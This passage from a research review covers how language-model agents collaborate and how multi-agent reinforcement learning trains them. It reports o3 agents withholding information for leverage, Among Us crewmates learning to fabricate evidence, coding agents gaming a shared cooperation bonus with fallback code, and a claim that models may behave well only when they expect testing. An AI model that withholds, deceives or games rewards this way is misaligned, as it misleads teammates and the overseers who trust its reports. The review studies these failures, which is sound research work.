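The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. Automating its requests should have made the work easier, yet its score fell from 50.4 to 17.2 percent. It had answered 94.6 percent of requests at baseline, so unwillingness seems an unlikely cause. The software asked every listed holder for every missing piece in every round, and o3-mini may have struggled to handle so many requests. GPT-5 mini's score also fell, by about half. For these two models, the test seems to measure both willingness to collaborate and the ability to handle many requests.

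Even for o3, withholding explains only part of the low score. With requests automated, it submitted only 42.6 percent of the tasks for which it held every piece, whereas an agent that merely refused to help others would still have submitted its own finished work. o3 completed 31 tasks in this version, so about 73 were probably ready to submit, or 36 percent of the ceiling. Submitting all of them would have more than doubled its score but left it far below 94.9 percent, so the failure to share still explains more of the shortfall.

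The private thoughts o3 recorded also support this reading. The prompt asked agents to write down such thoughts along with their actions, and Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of them for phrases about withholding information or gaining leverage. These phrases appeared in 39.3 percent of o3's thoughts, 0.1 percent of o3-mini's, and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market and nothing to bargain for. The low figure for o3-mini is another reason to doubt that it was unwilling.

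These private thoughts are part of an agent's output and may rationalise a choice instead of causing it. The prompt also showed every agent a board listing revenues, which could have suggested a competition. When the researchers hid the board, along with system messages and the agents' earlier thoughts, GPT-5 mini completed 49 percent more tasks. o3 improved by 22 percent, but its results varied too much between runs to be sure of the effect.

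### Explicit protocols and small bonuses

Yadav and colleagues also tried to improve the results by changing the framework. In one change, they added the three-step policy to the prompt, telling agents to request what they needed, send what others requested and submit tasks as soon as they could. This doubled GPT-5 mini's output and raised DeepSeek-R1's by 78 percent. Output from o3 rose by 83 percent but reached only 30.8 percent of the ceiling.

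The other change paid the sender 1,000 dollars of simulated revenue for each piece shared, compared with 10,000 for a finished task. o3's output nearly tripled, to 49 percent of the ceiling. One would expect this if o3 had been treating its own revenue as the goal, since sharing now increased that revenue. Models that already shared freely, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, barely changed.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that protocols help models that lack competence, while bonuses help those that lack willingness. This fits o3 well but not GPT-5 mini. They class GPT-5 mini as unwilling based on the automation test, but when the protocol helps it more than the bonus does, they describe it as limited by competence. A plain instruction to answer requests could improve either competence or willingness, so we can't tell from a gain under the protocol which one was missing.

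Since these are framework changes, a developer who removes the bonus or the protocol should expect the old behaviour to return.

### Whether capability brings collaboration

In the mazes, larger models and those that reason at length before answering tended to collaborate better, with exceptions such as Grok 3 mini. Similarly, Sun and colleagues found that stronger models lost less of their solo score when working with a partner on split puzzles. Both tasks reward careful description and checking, so better reasoning should also make a model a better partner.

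Yadav and colleagues found no such relationship. They compared each model's baseline result with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and found a correlation of 0.16. But with only eight models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, which is consistent with either a strong negative or a strong positive relationship. The study shows that a capable model can be a poor helper, as o3 was, but it is too small to show that capability makes no difference on average.

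o3 is an especially useful case because it appears in both experiments. It was among the best partners in the mazes and the second worst in the helping game. In a maze the two agents succeed or fail together, and neither can finish alone. In the helping game each agent sees its own revenue, and helping others adds nothing to it. The difference suggests that o3 had the skill to collaborate but used it less reliably when the benefit went to someone else. A test that measures only skill, or only willingness, would have given a misleading picture of o3.

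GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the most coding tasks in pairs, but they also completed the most alone. MiniMax-M2, a middling coder, lost the largest share of its solo successes when paired. The weakest coder, Qwen3-30B, lost the smallest share, probably because it had so few successes to lose. Capability raises the team's score fairly reliably, but five models are too few to establish how it affects the share of solo successes that pairs retain.

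### Checking what agents think they have agreed on

Scores show that a team failed, but not when its members stopped understanding each other. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) try to measure that understanding directly in *CollabSim*. They adapted four experiments on human teamwork for language models. After every action, they asked each agent what it thought the state of the task was, what its teammates intended and why it had acted as it did. They compared the agents' answers using a model that scores how similar two texts are in meaning.

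The experiments used GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Qwen3.6 and Llama-4, and varied the length or frequency of messages, group size and what agents could see of each other's progress. The answers do not correlate closely with success. In the basic version of a trading game, Llama-4 agents had a higher grounding score than Claude agents (0.88 versus 0.79) but earned far less (173 versus 285).

Similar answers can also hide a misunderstanding. The two Grok 3 agents in the maze would both have reported a wall at (1,2) while meaning different cells, and a comparison of their words would have counted this as agreement. Asking both agents to draw the maze would have exposed the error.

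## Training agents on the team's result

The sharing bonus that nearly tripled o3's output in the helping game works only while it is part of the framework. Training could make the effect last by changing the model's weights. But ordinary post-training mostly rewards a model for its own answers. The score usually does not depend on whether another agent could have used the answer or whether the model made good use of what another agent told it.

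### The argument against training in isolation

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that this gap is present throughout model development. The paper reports no new experiments, and four of its five authors work at Google DeepMind.

They call an approach solipsistic when it treats the world as if it does not react to the model. Pre-training uses a fixed body of text. Post-training often uses a reward model that stays frozen while the language model improves, and benchmark questions stay the same however well the model does. Other people and agents appear only as patterns to predict.

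Once a model is in use, other agents do react to it. In the paper's opening example, three rival booking systems learn to make phantom reservations so that their users are sure of a table. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms react to the apparent demand. Each system meets its own objective, but restaurants that are officially full end the evening with empty tables.

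In the standard model of a single agent, *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′, and it does not depend on the agent's policy π. If other parties adapt to the policy, this probability does depend on π and is written *P*π(*s*′ | *s*, *a*). Further training on old data can then make the agent worse in practice. The paper calls this the self-undermining property.

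The proof holds only if the other parties' adaptations hurt the agent more than its direct improvement helps it. Teammates with a shared goal would normally adapt in ways that help, so the proof does not cover them. The paper also uses "cooperation" to mean the process by which a whole society settles on good arrangements, which is much broader than two agents finishing a task. Still, a model that never trained with partners that react to it has never been rewarded for handling them well, and this more modest point does apply to teams.

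Models do get some practice with partners, though, because much post-training concerns conversations with users. Trivedi and colleagues accept that models can learn to ask clarifying questions and to defer, but reply that the feedback in training comes from a fixed source. After release, users change what they want, other parties look for weaknesses, and a capable model may behave well only when it expects a test.

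This reply is about whether good behaviour lasts after release. It does not show that habits learned with users fail to carry over to other agents, and some evidence suggests they do carry over. In the mazes, o3 set up a shared notation without being told to. But it withheld information in the helping game, so whatever taught it to collaborate did not make it collaborate reliably.

The paper is also too pessimistic about scale, at least for teams with a common goal. It argues that if scale were enough, failures among interacting agents would have shrunk as models became more capable, and that they have not. But on the split puzzles described earlier, stronger models lost less of their solo score when they worked in pairs.

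### One reward for the whole team

Researchers have begun to train language models together, although Trivedi and colleagues say such work remains peripheral to how companies build their leading models. *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) formulates collaboration between models as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP).

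At turn *t*, the task is in a state *s*ₜ that no agent sees in full. Agent *i* receives a prompt *o*ᵢ,ₜ containing part of it, and keeps a history *h*ᵢ,ₜ of its earlier prompts and replies. Its policy πᵢ, here a language model, uses that history to write a reply *a*ᵢ,ₜ. All *n* replies together determine the next state and a single reward,

*r*ₜ = *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*₁,ₜ, …, *a*ₙ,ₜ).

Training adjusts the agents' policies to maximize the expected total reward, E[Σₜ *r*ₜ]. In a HiddenBench task, for example, the state would include every fact, each agent's prompt would contain the facts given to that agent, the replies would be messages and votes, and the reward could be 1 for a correct group decision and 0 otherwise.

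Liu and colleagues use a small game to explain why agents should share one reward instead of each having their own. Two agents can each help or hold back, and the team earns 10 if both help, 7 if one does and 0 if neither does. With separate rewards, each agent gets 5 when both help, but when only one helps, the helper gets 1 and the other gets 6. Each agent then does better by holding back whenever the other helps, so the pair settles on a total of 7 instead of 10. If both choose at random, the average total is 6.

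With a shared reward, an agent that stops helping lowers its own reward from 10 to 7. Training might still miss the best combination, but neither agent gains by abandoning it. The drawback is that the reward contains no information about which agent's actions earned it.

### Scoring four attempts at one problem

A reward of 1 means little without knowing how hard the task was. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, deals with this by running the same task several times and comparing the results. With *N* attempts and rewards *R*₁ to *R*ₙ, the advantage of attempt *i* is

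*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − μ) / σ,

where μ is the mean reward of the group and σ its standard deviation.

Take a team of two agents. A thinker suggests how to solve a mathematics problem, and a solver reads the suggestion and writes the answer. They try one problem four times and succeed only the first time, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is

σ = √[(0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4] = √0.1875 ≈ 0.433.

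The successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training makes the text of the successful attempt more likely and that of the failures less likely, in proportion to these numbers. If all four attempts had succeeded, or all had failed, every reward would have equalled the mean, so every advantage would have been zero and the group would not have contributed to training.

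When a team shares a reward, every message in the attempt gets the same advantage, so the thinker's suggestion and the solver's answer both get 1.73.

### Rewarding useful discussion in MAPoRL

*MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to debate. Each agent first answers a question alone. In later rounds, it reads everyone's earlier answers and writes a new one. A majority vote in the last round decides the team's answer.

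A separate verifier model scores each answer by estimating the probability that it is correct. It judged solutions correctly 91 percent of the time on GSM8K (school mathematics) and 92 percent on ANLI (deciding whether one statement follows from another). An agent's reward for an answer is the average of that answer's score and the mean score of all agents in each later round. Suppose one of two agents gives a second-round answer that scores 0.2 but contains an idea the other agent uses, and their third-round answers score 0.9 and 0.7. The reward for the second-round answer is then (0.2 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.5.

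The main text defines the reward this way, but the experimental settings mention a "cumulative" reward, which is the name of a variant that counts only the agent's own later answers. It is therefore unclear how much the reward in the reported runs depended on the agents' influence on each other.

Park, Han and colleagues also tried bonuses for correction and persuasion. An agent can earn a correction bonus for changing a wrong answer to a right one, with separate settings for when most of the other agents are right and when most are wrong. It can earn a persuasion bonus when the majority moves from wrong to right after its answer, even if that answer was wrong, since a flawed attempt may contain a useful step. Changes from right to wrong bring matching penalties.

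The first bonus, for agreeing with a correct majority, worked mainly by teaching agents to keep their answers. They gave up right answers in 2.7 percent of cases instead of 5.3 percent, but they also corrected wrong answers slightly less often, in 21.9 percent of cases instead of 22.9 percent. The persuasion bonuses changed the majority's behaviour by fractions of a percentage point, and the column labels in the results table don't match its definitions, so these results are weak evidence either way.

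For the main experiment, the researchers trained two copies of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, and tested teams of three. They trained the models only on the second and third rounds, not on their first answers. The most informative test used a different kind of question from those used in training.

| Trained on → tested on | Agents | Round 1 (% correct) | Round 2 (% correct) | Round 3 (% correct) |
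|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference → mathematics | Untrained | 67.7 | 68.8 | 64.0 |
| | Trained | 67.7 | 71.2 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics → inference | Untrained | 48.2 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| | Trained | 48.2 | 49.9 | 50.7 |

In mathematics, the trained team finished 8 points ahead of the untrained team. Discussion raised the trained team's score by 4.3 points from the first vote and lowered the untrained team's by 3.7, so nearly half of the lead came from avoiding that loss.

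### Training together and training alone

*MAPoRL* also gives a theoretical reason to train partners together. In its simplest game, two agents play two turns. Working alone pays *R*ᵢₙ𝒹 in each turn, and trying to collaborate pays a smaller amount, *R*꜀ₒₗ. If both try to collaborate in the first turn, each gets 1 in the second. Against a partner that collaborates with a fixed probability *p*, an agent should collaborate only if

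(1 − *R*ᵢₙ𝒹) × *p* ≥ *R*ᵢₙ𝒹 − *R*꜀ₒₗ.

Suppose working alone gives a reward of 0.5 and collaborating gives 0.3. The agent should then collaborate if *p*, the probability that its partner collaborates, is at least 0.4, so a model trained with a partner that collaborates 30 percent of the time will learn to work alone. According to the proof in the paper's appendix, two agents will settle on collaboration if both learn and each keeps a little randomness in its choices.

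The case for joint training is narrower than this suggests. The appendix gives the same condition for joint learners as for an agent whose fixed partner collaborates half the time, so in the two-turn game a reasonably cooperative fixed partner would do just as well. In games of 10 and 20 turns, joint learners did collaborate more in the first turn than agents facing partners fixed at 50, 60 or 70 percent collaboration, but the researchers computed these strategies mathematically. None of the main experiments trains a language model with a fixed partner, which is the comparison a developer would want.

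They compared reinforcement learning with imitation. They generated 12,800 discussions between untrained models, kept the best 1,280 and trained a model to reproduce them. Accuracy in mathematics fell by about 11 points in both the second and third rounds. In this case, imitating good discussions evidently did not work as a substitute for a reward, although a larger or better-chosen set of examples might have worked.

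### Writing and coding without messages in MAGRPO

Liu and colleagues adapted GRPO to teams and called the method MAGRPO. It samples a group of joint attempts, computes one advantage for each and uses that advantage to update every agent. It subtracts the mean but, unlike the usual formula, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the four attempts above would get 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25.

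In the writing experiments, two copies of Qwen3-1.7B worked at the same time without seeing each other's text. In one task, the first agent wrote a short summary of a Reddit post and the second wrote a longer one. In the other task, they expanded a scientific abstract into two parts of an introduction. After training, the pairs scored 94.5 percent of the maximum reward for summaries and 93.1 percent for introductions. A single untrained Qwen3-4B scored 36.7 and 44.9 percent, and the trained pairs were about three times as fast. However, untrained pairs that wrote one after the other scored 87.7 percent on introductions.

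These scores measure form. The reward for summaries depends on whether the second text is 1.6 to 3.2 times as long as the first, whether the two share some vocabulary, and whether they use several kinds of transition words. It does not depend on whether either summary is accurate. The prompts did not give the target lengths, so the agents had to learn them from the reward. This is coordination of a sort, but each agent can achieve it by always writing to its own fixed length, without responding to its partner.

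In the more demanding coding experiments, a helper agent writes an auxiliary function and a main agent writes the function that solves the problem, again without seeing each other's work. The reward depends on the functions' structure and syntax and their results on unit tests, with a cooperation bonus if the main function uses the auxiliary one. The agents trained on HumanEval, which was also used in the AgentVerse tests, and on CoopHumanEval, which includes problems that divide more naturally into two parts.

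| Set-up | HumanEval tests passed (%) | CoopHumanEval tests passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One 7B model | 64.8 | 63.4 |
| One 7B model, trained | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Two untrained 3B models, in parallel | 42.5 | 40.1 |
| Two untrained 3B models, one after the other | 56.4 | 55.2 |
| Two trained 3B models, in parallel | 61.6 | 71.2 |
| Two trained 3B models, with error reports between turns | 68.4 | 75.0 |

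The agents in the last row scored highest, but they received error reports from code checkers and test runs, and the paper does not describe giving the single models this help. Parallel pairs are a fairer comparison. Their test pass rate was 4 points lower than the trained single model's on HumanEval and 4.5 points higher on CoopHumanEval. The lead on CoopHumanEval depends on how many tries each system gets. With ten tries per problem, the trained single model produced a fully correct program 83.7 percent of the time, compared with 81.2 percent for the trained pair.

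The trained pair scored 19 points higher than an untrained pair on HumanEval and 31 points higher on CoopHumanEval. The two agents learned to write code that fits together, even though they could not communicate.

### When one agent does all the work

Some of that code also shows the weakness of a shared reward. One program must return the larger of two values, which may be numbers or text. The helper's function crashes on some mixtures of numbers and text. The main agent calls this function but adds its own complete solution in case the call fails. When the backup gives the right answer, both agents earn the team's reward, and the program also qualifies for the cooperation bonus. Liu and colleagues describe such fallbacks as common.

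Credit assignment is the problem of working out which agent deserves the reward. Suppose that in the first of the four attempts at the mathematics problem, the thinker wrote only "Good luck!" and the solver found the answer by itself. In the second, the thinker gave a sound plan but the solver made an arithmetic mistake. The encouragement still gets an advantage of 1.73 and the plan gets −0.58, so training makes encouragement more likely and sound plans less likely.

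Over many attempts, these errors tend to cancel out. If sound plans raise the chance of success, they will receive a higher average reward than encouragement. But a model may need a great many attempts to detect a small difference, and the difference will be small if the solver usually succeeds alone. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2025) add in *MAESTRO* that a team-wide reward also fails to separate the quality of an agent's reasoning from the correctness of the final decision.

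### Removing a message and scoring again

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, try to identify the thinker's contribution by asking what would have happened without it. In their method, CCPO, the solver also answers the question without the thinker's message. The thinker's credit is

Δ = *R*ₜₑₐₘ − *R*ₛₒₗₒ.

The thinker gets a reward of 1 if the team is right and the solver alone is wrong, 0 if both are right or both are wrong, and −1 if its message turned a right answer into a wrong one. The solver can't be scored this way, because removing it would leave no answer to score. Its reward instead combines the team's result with its solo result, giving more weight to the team's result when the thinker has a record of helping.

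The solo answers in this definition come from separate runs in which the solver never sees the thinker's message, so they can show that a question was easy but not which of the four messages was best. The next table gives the thinker's credit in each of the four attempts, after subtracting the group mean but before CCPO's final rescaling. The last two columns both assume two successes in four solo runs, but in different orders.

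| Thinker's message | Team's result | Shared reward | Credit if solo runs score 1, 0, 1, 0 | Credit if solo runs score 0, 1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good luck!" | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Sound plan | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| Wrong formula | 0 | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| Sound plan | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 |

In the first order, the method seems to work well, since it penalizes the wrong formula and gives the encouragement no special credit. In the second, which differs only by luck, it rewards the encouragement and penalizes both plans. GRPO's group mean already accounts for the question's difficulty, so an extra solo run for each attempt mostly adds noise to the thinker's reward. Running the solver several times on each message would distinguish the messages better, but it would take more compute.

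This is consistent with the paper's theorem, which shows that subtracting the solo result leaves the average update unchanged and reduces noise only when the solo result is a better reference point than zero. CCPO's extra rescaling may also affect the results, and the change to the solver's reward could help, but the experiments do not separate these effects.

The measured gains over a shared reward were small. On 500 mathematics problems, CCPO raised the accuracy of four teams by 1.0, 1.6, 2.2 and 1.4 points. On the smaller AMC23 set, it raised a Llama 3.1 8B team's score from 25 to 35 percent but lowered a Qwen2.5-7B team's score from 57.5 to 45. With a different training method, GSPO, a team of Olmo 3 7B models scored lower on the 500 problems under CCPO (84.4 percent) than with a shared reward (87.0 percent). Li, Tian and colleagues ran each experiment once and did not match computation,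 and they advise caution about small differences.

### A separate average for each agent

The reward can also mislead training when some agents speak more often than others. In *Dr. MAS* (2026), Feng, Zheng and colleagues replace the group's mean and standard deviation with separate figures for each agent, calculated only from the steps in which that agent acts:

*A*ᵢ,ₖ = (*R*ᵢ − μₖ) / σₖ.

Suppose a third agent, a checker, had spoken once in each of the first two attempts at the mathematics problem and not at all in the others. Its rewards are 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Under the group's figures its advantages would be 1.73 and −0.58, and under its own they are 1 and −1. The paper shows that the group's figures multiply the typical squared size of an agent's update by roughly

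[σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²] / σ².

For the checker, this factor is (0.25 + 0.0625) / 0.1875 ≈ 1.67. If an agent's rewards differ greatly from the group's, the factor can be much larger, and a few very large updates may ruin training.

Feng, Zheng and colleagues tested this with a solver and a verifier on mathematics, and with a verifier, a searcher and an answering agent on questions that need a search tool. The agents in a team either shared one set of weights and differed only in their prompts, or each had their own weights. The table gives average accuracy over 16 tries per question.

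| Task and model | One trained agent (%) | Shared weights, group average → own average (%) | Separate weights, group average → own average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 55.9 | 56.8 → 59.0 | 57.5 → 61.1 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 57.8 → 62.3 | 58.1 → 60.7 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | 32.5 | 34.8 → 36.7 | 34.5 → 36.9 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | 42.1 | 41.5 → 42.5 | 28.0 → 43.8 |

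The paper reports an overall relative gain of 15.2 percent on search. Most of it comes from the Qwen2.5-7B team with separate weights, whose ordinary training collapsed when the agents stopped using search altogether. The other three search teams gained between 1 and about 2.4 points. Preventing a collapse is still valuable, and adjusting only the standard deviation raised the collapsed team's score from 28.0 to 42.9.

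As the researchers say, separate averages do not solve the credit problem, because every agent still receives the team's result. In the original pair, the thinker and solver each speak once in every attempt, so their separate averages equal the group's. The thinker that wrote "Good luck!" would still get 1.73.

### Collaboration, task skill or habits shared with a partner

A team's score may rise only because one agent got better at the task. Li, Tian and colleagues also tested their trained teams without the thinker, which makes it possible to check this. Their Llama 3.1 8B team scored 46.2 percent before training and 53.4 percent after it. The trained solver scored 52.0 percent without the thinker, so most of the improvement did not depend on the thinker's message. The message mattered more for Qwen2.5-1.5B, where removing it lowered the score from 61.0 to 56.4 percent.

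Park, Han and colleagues have better evidence against this explanation. Without discussion, their trained models answered 60.4 to 61.1 percent of mathematics questions correctly, compared with 60.9 percent for the untrained model, so training had not made them better at answering alone. But it may have made them better at revising any draft, whether a partner's or their own. Having a model review three of its own drafts, before and after training, would show how much of the gain depends on having partners.

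The improvement in *MAPoRL* also carried over to a new kind of question and from two agents to three. These results support transfer between tasks, but because the discussion format stayed the same, they do not show that the agents would collaborate well in another framework, as cultivation requires. All the trained models had about 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and came out in 2024 or 2025, so the size of any benefit for the leading models of late 2026 is unknown.

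Agents that train together can also develop habits that suit only each other. A main agent in MAGRPO might learn to expect a list from its helper every time, or to write a backup because the helper's code often crashes. Both habits raise the pair's score but could be useless or harmful with a different helper. Using different models in one team does not rule this out. Feng, Zheng and colleagues trained a Qwen verifier with two smaller Llama agents and got almost the same accuracy as with three Qwen agents, but they tested each agent with the same partners it had trained with.

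The coding experiment would be a good place to test for such habits. Researchers could train several pairs separately, then test each main agent with its own helper, an untrained helper, a helper from another pair and one built on a different developer's model. On CoopHumanEval, trained pairs passed 71.2 percent of the tests and untrained pairs 40.1 percent. If a main agent still scored near 71 percent with an unfamiliar helper of similar coding skill, it would have learned something general about working with others, whereas a drop towards 40 percent would suggest it had learned to work specifically with its own partner.

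## Rewarding messages that help teammates

When a team shares one reward, an agent that writes "Good luck!" can receive as much reward as one that supplies a sound plan. Researchers can avoid this by rewarding each message according to how much it helps its recipients. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues tried this in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), using a version of the game Among Us in which four "crewmates" must work out which player is an impostor. Between messages, each crewmate was asked whom it would vote for. The speaker's reward was the rise in the total probability that the crewmates gave to the real impostor.

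The researchers also trained crewmates to identify the impostor from what they had seen and heard. Together the two methods doubled the win rate over ordinary reinforcement learning, although adding the reward for speaking to the listening training helped relatively little. The crewmates learned to make up evidence, because a convincing lie that implicated the impostor raised their reward just as a true report did.

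Chen, Lin and colleagues also reward a message for its effect on listeners, but add a fact check. Their method, CoSIR (Collaboration via Surprisal-based Information Rewards), trains models in a simple game where software can track what each agent knows and whether each statement is true.

### A table that no agent sees in full

The game has four options, each rated on five attributes as poor (−1), average (0) or good (+1). The option with the highest total is best, and the software discards rating tables where two options tie for first. Two to four agents each receive some of the ratings and discuss them in ordinary language. One agent may know Option A's safety rating while its teammates do not.

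A program called the Bayesian evaluator calculates the probability that each option is best, given the ratings an agent has seen or heard. It considers every complete table that fits those ratings and has a single best option. An option's probability is the share of these tables in which it is best.

Suppose an agent knows every rating except one of Option A's. A's known ratings add up to 2, B's total is also 2, and C and D are further behind. If the missing rating is −1, B wins. If it is 0, A and B tie, so the evaluator ignores that table. If it is +1, A wins. A and B therefore each have a 1/2 probability of winning. An ideal reasoner would conclude this, but the model playing the agent may well conclude something else.

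### The value of a statement in bits

Let *K*ᵢ be the ratings available to agent *i*, and *y*∗ the option that really is best. The team's surprisal is

Φ = −Σᵢ log₂ *P*(*y*∗ | *K*ᵢ).

Φ is zero when every agent has enough information to be certain of the right option, and it rises as the right option looks less likely. The value of a message is how much it lowers Φ.

Suppose only Agent 1 knows that Option A is rated +1 for safety. For Agents 2 and 3, the right option starts with a probability of 1/4, and hearing the rating raises this to 1/2. Surprisal falls from 2 bits to 1 for each of them, so the message is worth 2 bits in total. The game randomly drops 30 percent of ordinary deliveries, so the software multiplies this value by 0.7. It then subtracts 0.01 to account for reading the statement, which leaves a reward of 1.39.

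If Agent 1 repeats the rating to teammates who already have it, no probabilities change, and the repetition earns −0.01. Repeating it can still earn a positive reward if a teammate missed the first message. "Good luck!" contains no rating, so it earns nothing as a statement.

An agent could also lower the team's surprisal by inventing a rating that favours the right option. The software therefore gives positive credit only for true statements that the speaker read in its briefing or heard from a teammate. A lucky guess earns no credit, and a fabricated rating incurs a further penalty of 0.04. If the fabrication makes the right option look less likely, the speaker also loses credit equal to that damage. An agent that accurately repeats a teammate's false rating incurs only the reading penalty.

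True statements can also mislead temporarily. The best option may have one poor rating, and a teammate who hears that rating first will think less of the option. The software counts the value of such a statement as zero instead of negative, so that training does not penalize agents for reporting inconvenient facts. A speaker usually can't tell which facts will mislead. But a true rating never raises the surprisal of the best option when averaged over the tables that the listener still considers possible, because the average reduction is the mutual information between the rating and the best option, which is never negative.

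### Crediting questions and the use of answers

A question gives teammates no new rating, so the evaluator values it by how much a truthful answer would help. If Agent 2 asks for Option A's safety rating before Agent 1 has shared it, and the answer would raise the probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for both Agents 2 and 3, the question is worth 2 bits. Agent 2 earns this reward when it asks, whether or not anyone replies.

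Chen and colleagues cap the value at 2 bits and multiply it by the probability that the agent holding the rating will get another turn. Asking about a rating the agent has already heard earns less, and repeating a question that is still unanswered earns nothing. Agents lose 0.1 for requesting a rating that is in their own briefing or that no teammate has. An agent also loses 0.1 each time it takes a turn without answering a question it could answer, which addresses the sort of withholding seen in o3.

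A team also needs its members to use what they hear. Chu and Shen treat selecting evidence and using it as separate requirements, and CoSIR rewards both. At intervals during the game, an agent privately names its choice and gives a total for each option. Its reward is

*P*(chosen option | *K*ᵢ) + share of totals that are correct.

An agent that picks an option with a probability of 0.6 and gets three of the four totals right earns 0.6 + 0.75 = 1.35. Both parts of the reward depend on the evidence available to the agent, so it does not lose credit for a wrong choice that was reasonable because its teammates had not shared information.

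During training, one model plays every agent. At each turn, it writes 16 possible messages. The software scores them all against the same conversation, then continues with one chosen at random. This compares the messages directly, without the effect of luck later in the game. Credit for a rating goes to the words that state it. The model rarely asks useful questions at first, so the researchers add a few written examples.

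When Sarkar and colleagues trained all the crewmates at once, some groups settled on staying silent and voting out whoever spoke. The researchers prevented this by keeping one crewmate unchanged. In CoSIR, a fixed copy of Qwen3-8B and a set of rules extract the ratings from each message. Agents get no reward for messages this parser cannot interpret, which should discourage them from inventing a private code. But a sentence that the parser misinterprets will get the wrong reward, so the scoring is less exact than it appears from the mathematics.

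### Results on seven unfamiliar tasks

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B-it, all released in 2025, for three rounds of 60 games each. This took about 15 hours per model. They then tested the models on seven tasks that were absent from training. HiddenBench, BenchForm and the split puzzles from Sun and colleagues have appeared earlier. The others were:

- Silo-Bench, in which agents compute an answer from data divided among them;
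- SplitQA, a new set of 70 questions that each require facts from two documents held by different agents, while two more agents hold irrelevant documents;
- MathChat, in which a model solves mathematics problems with a program that runs its tools and returns feedback;
- Einstein Puzzles, logic puzzles from Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*.

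The researchers compared CoSIR with two methods that change only how the model is used. In Theory of Mind, each agent writes a private description of its teammates' likely beliefs before it speaks. In TalkHier, an agent drafts a message and revises it after receiving a review. The researchers also compared CoSIR with training in the same game that rewarded only the team's final result. The table gives the scores for Qwen3-8B as percentages.

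| Task | Untrained | Theory of Mind | TalkHier | Trained on team result | CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench | 64.2 | 68.9 | 65.4 | 67.3 | 75.0 |
| Silo-Bench | 63.5 | 71.7 | 68.6 | 68.3 | 68.9 |
| SplitQA | 57.5 | 56.4 | 53.9 | 57.5 | 60.0 |
| MathChat | 78.5 | 74.0 | 82.0 | 79.6 | 82.5 |
| BenchForm | 49.8 | 51.1 | 56.8 | 51.8 | 53.1 |
| Einstein Puzzles | 3.6 | 5.4 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
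| Split puzzles | 35.5 | 26.8 | 35.5 | 35.0 | 38.8 |
| Average | 50.4 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 52.0 | 54.9 |

The paper adds up the seven task scores, which makes the gain look larger than it is. CoSIR raised the sum from 352.6 to 384.4 out of 700, or about 4.5 points per task. It led training on the team's result (363.7) and TalkHier (364.6) by about 3 points per task. Qwen3-4B improved on its untrained version by an average of 3.5 points and Gemma by 4, and all three models improved on all seven tasks.

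The methods that leave the model unchanged still scored highest on some benchmarks. Theory of Mind did best on Silo-Bench with Qwen3-8B. TalkHier did best on BenchForm with Qwen3-8B and both smaller models, on SplitQA with Qwen3-4B and, by a negligible 0.03 points, on the split puzzles with Gemma. However, these methods lowered the average score for both smaller models, and they need two or three model calls per turn, while a CoSIR model needs one.

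### How far the skill transferred

A third of Qwen3-8B's total gain came from HiddenBench, which closely resembles part of the training. In the most common version of the rating game, four agents share a few ratings that favour a wrong option, and each usually holds one private rating that the team needs. HiddenBench has the same structure but replaces the ratings with facts in stories about storms and warehouses, so the model still had to transfer what it learned to different material. The average gain over the other six tasks was 3.5 points.

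Some of those six gains are uncertain. Scores rose by 2.5 points on SplitQA and 3.3 on the split puzzles, but repeated runs of the same model on these tasks typically differed by at least as much. MathChat pairs the model with a program, so gains there are weak evidence of better teamwork between models. Peng and colleagues found that agents could do well on their task, Einstein Puzzles, without communicating, and CoSIR scored only 6.3 percent on it.

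*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a more relevant test. It gave teams of 2 to 100 agents 30 kinds of computation, such as finding a maximum or sorting a list. The agents exchanged data actively but often failed to combine it. Even on the simplest tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded only 62 percent of the time, and no team of 50 or more succeeded on the hardest. Qwen3-8B's gain of 5.4 points fits the training, which rewarded agents for adding up ratings reported by others. It is hard to tell whether Qwen3-8B became a better teammate or only got better at adding up reported numbers.

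A broad rise in ability is unlikely to explain the gains, because the three models' scores on tests of school mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following changed by between −0.6 and +0.8 points. But both Qwen models already scored above 93 percent on the mathematics test, which left little room to improve, and none of the three tests requires a model to combine scattered facts. A more direct check would be to give one agent all the facts for each HiddenBench, Silo-Bench and SplitQA task, before and after training. Chen and colleagues do not report this solo baseline.

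The comparison with training on the team's result also changes more than one thing, because CoSIR received much more feedback per game. It scored all 16 messages at each turn, while the other method assigned the final result only to the conversation that took place. With only 180 games, a reward given once per game had little chance to separate good messages from bad ones. More games might have narrowed the gap, although learning from fewer games is itself useful.

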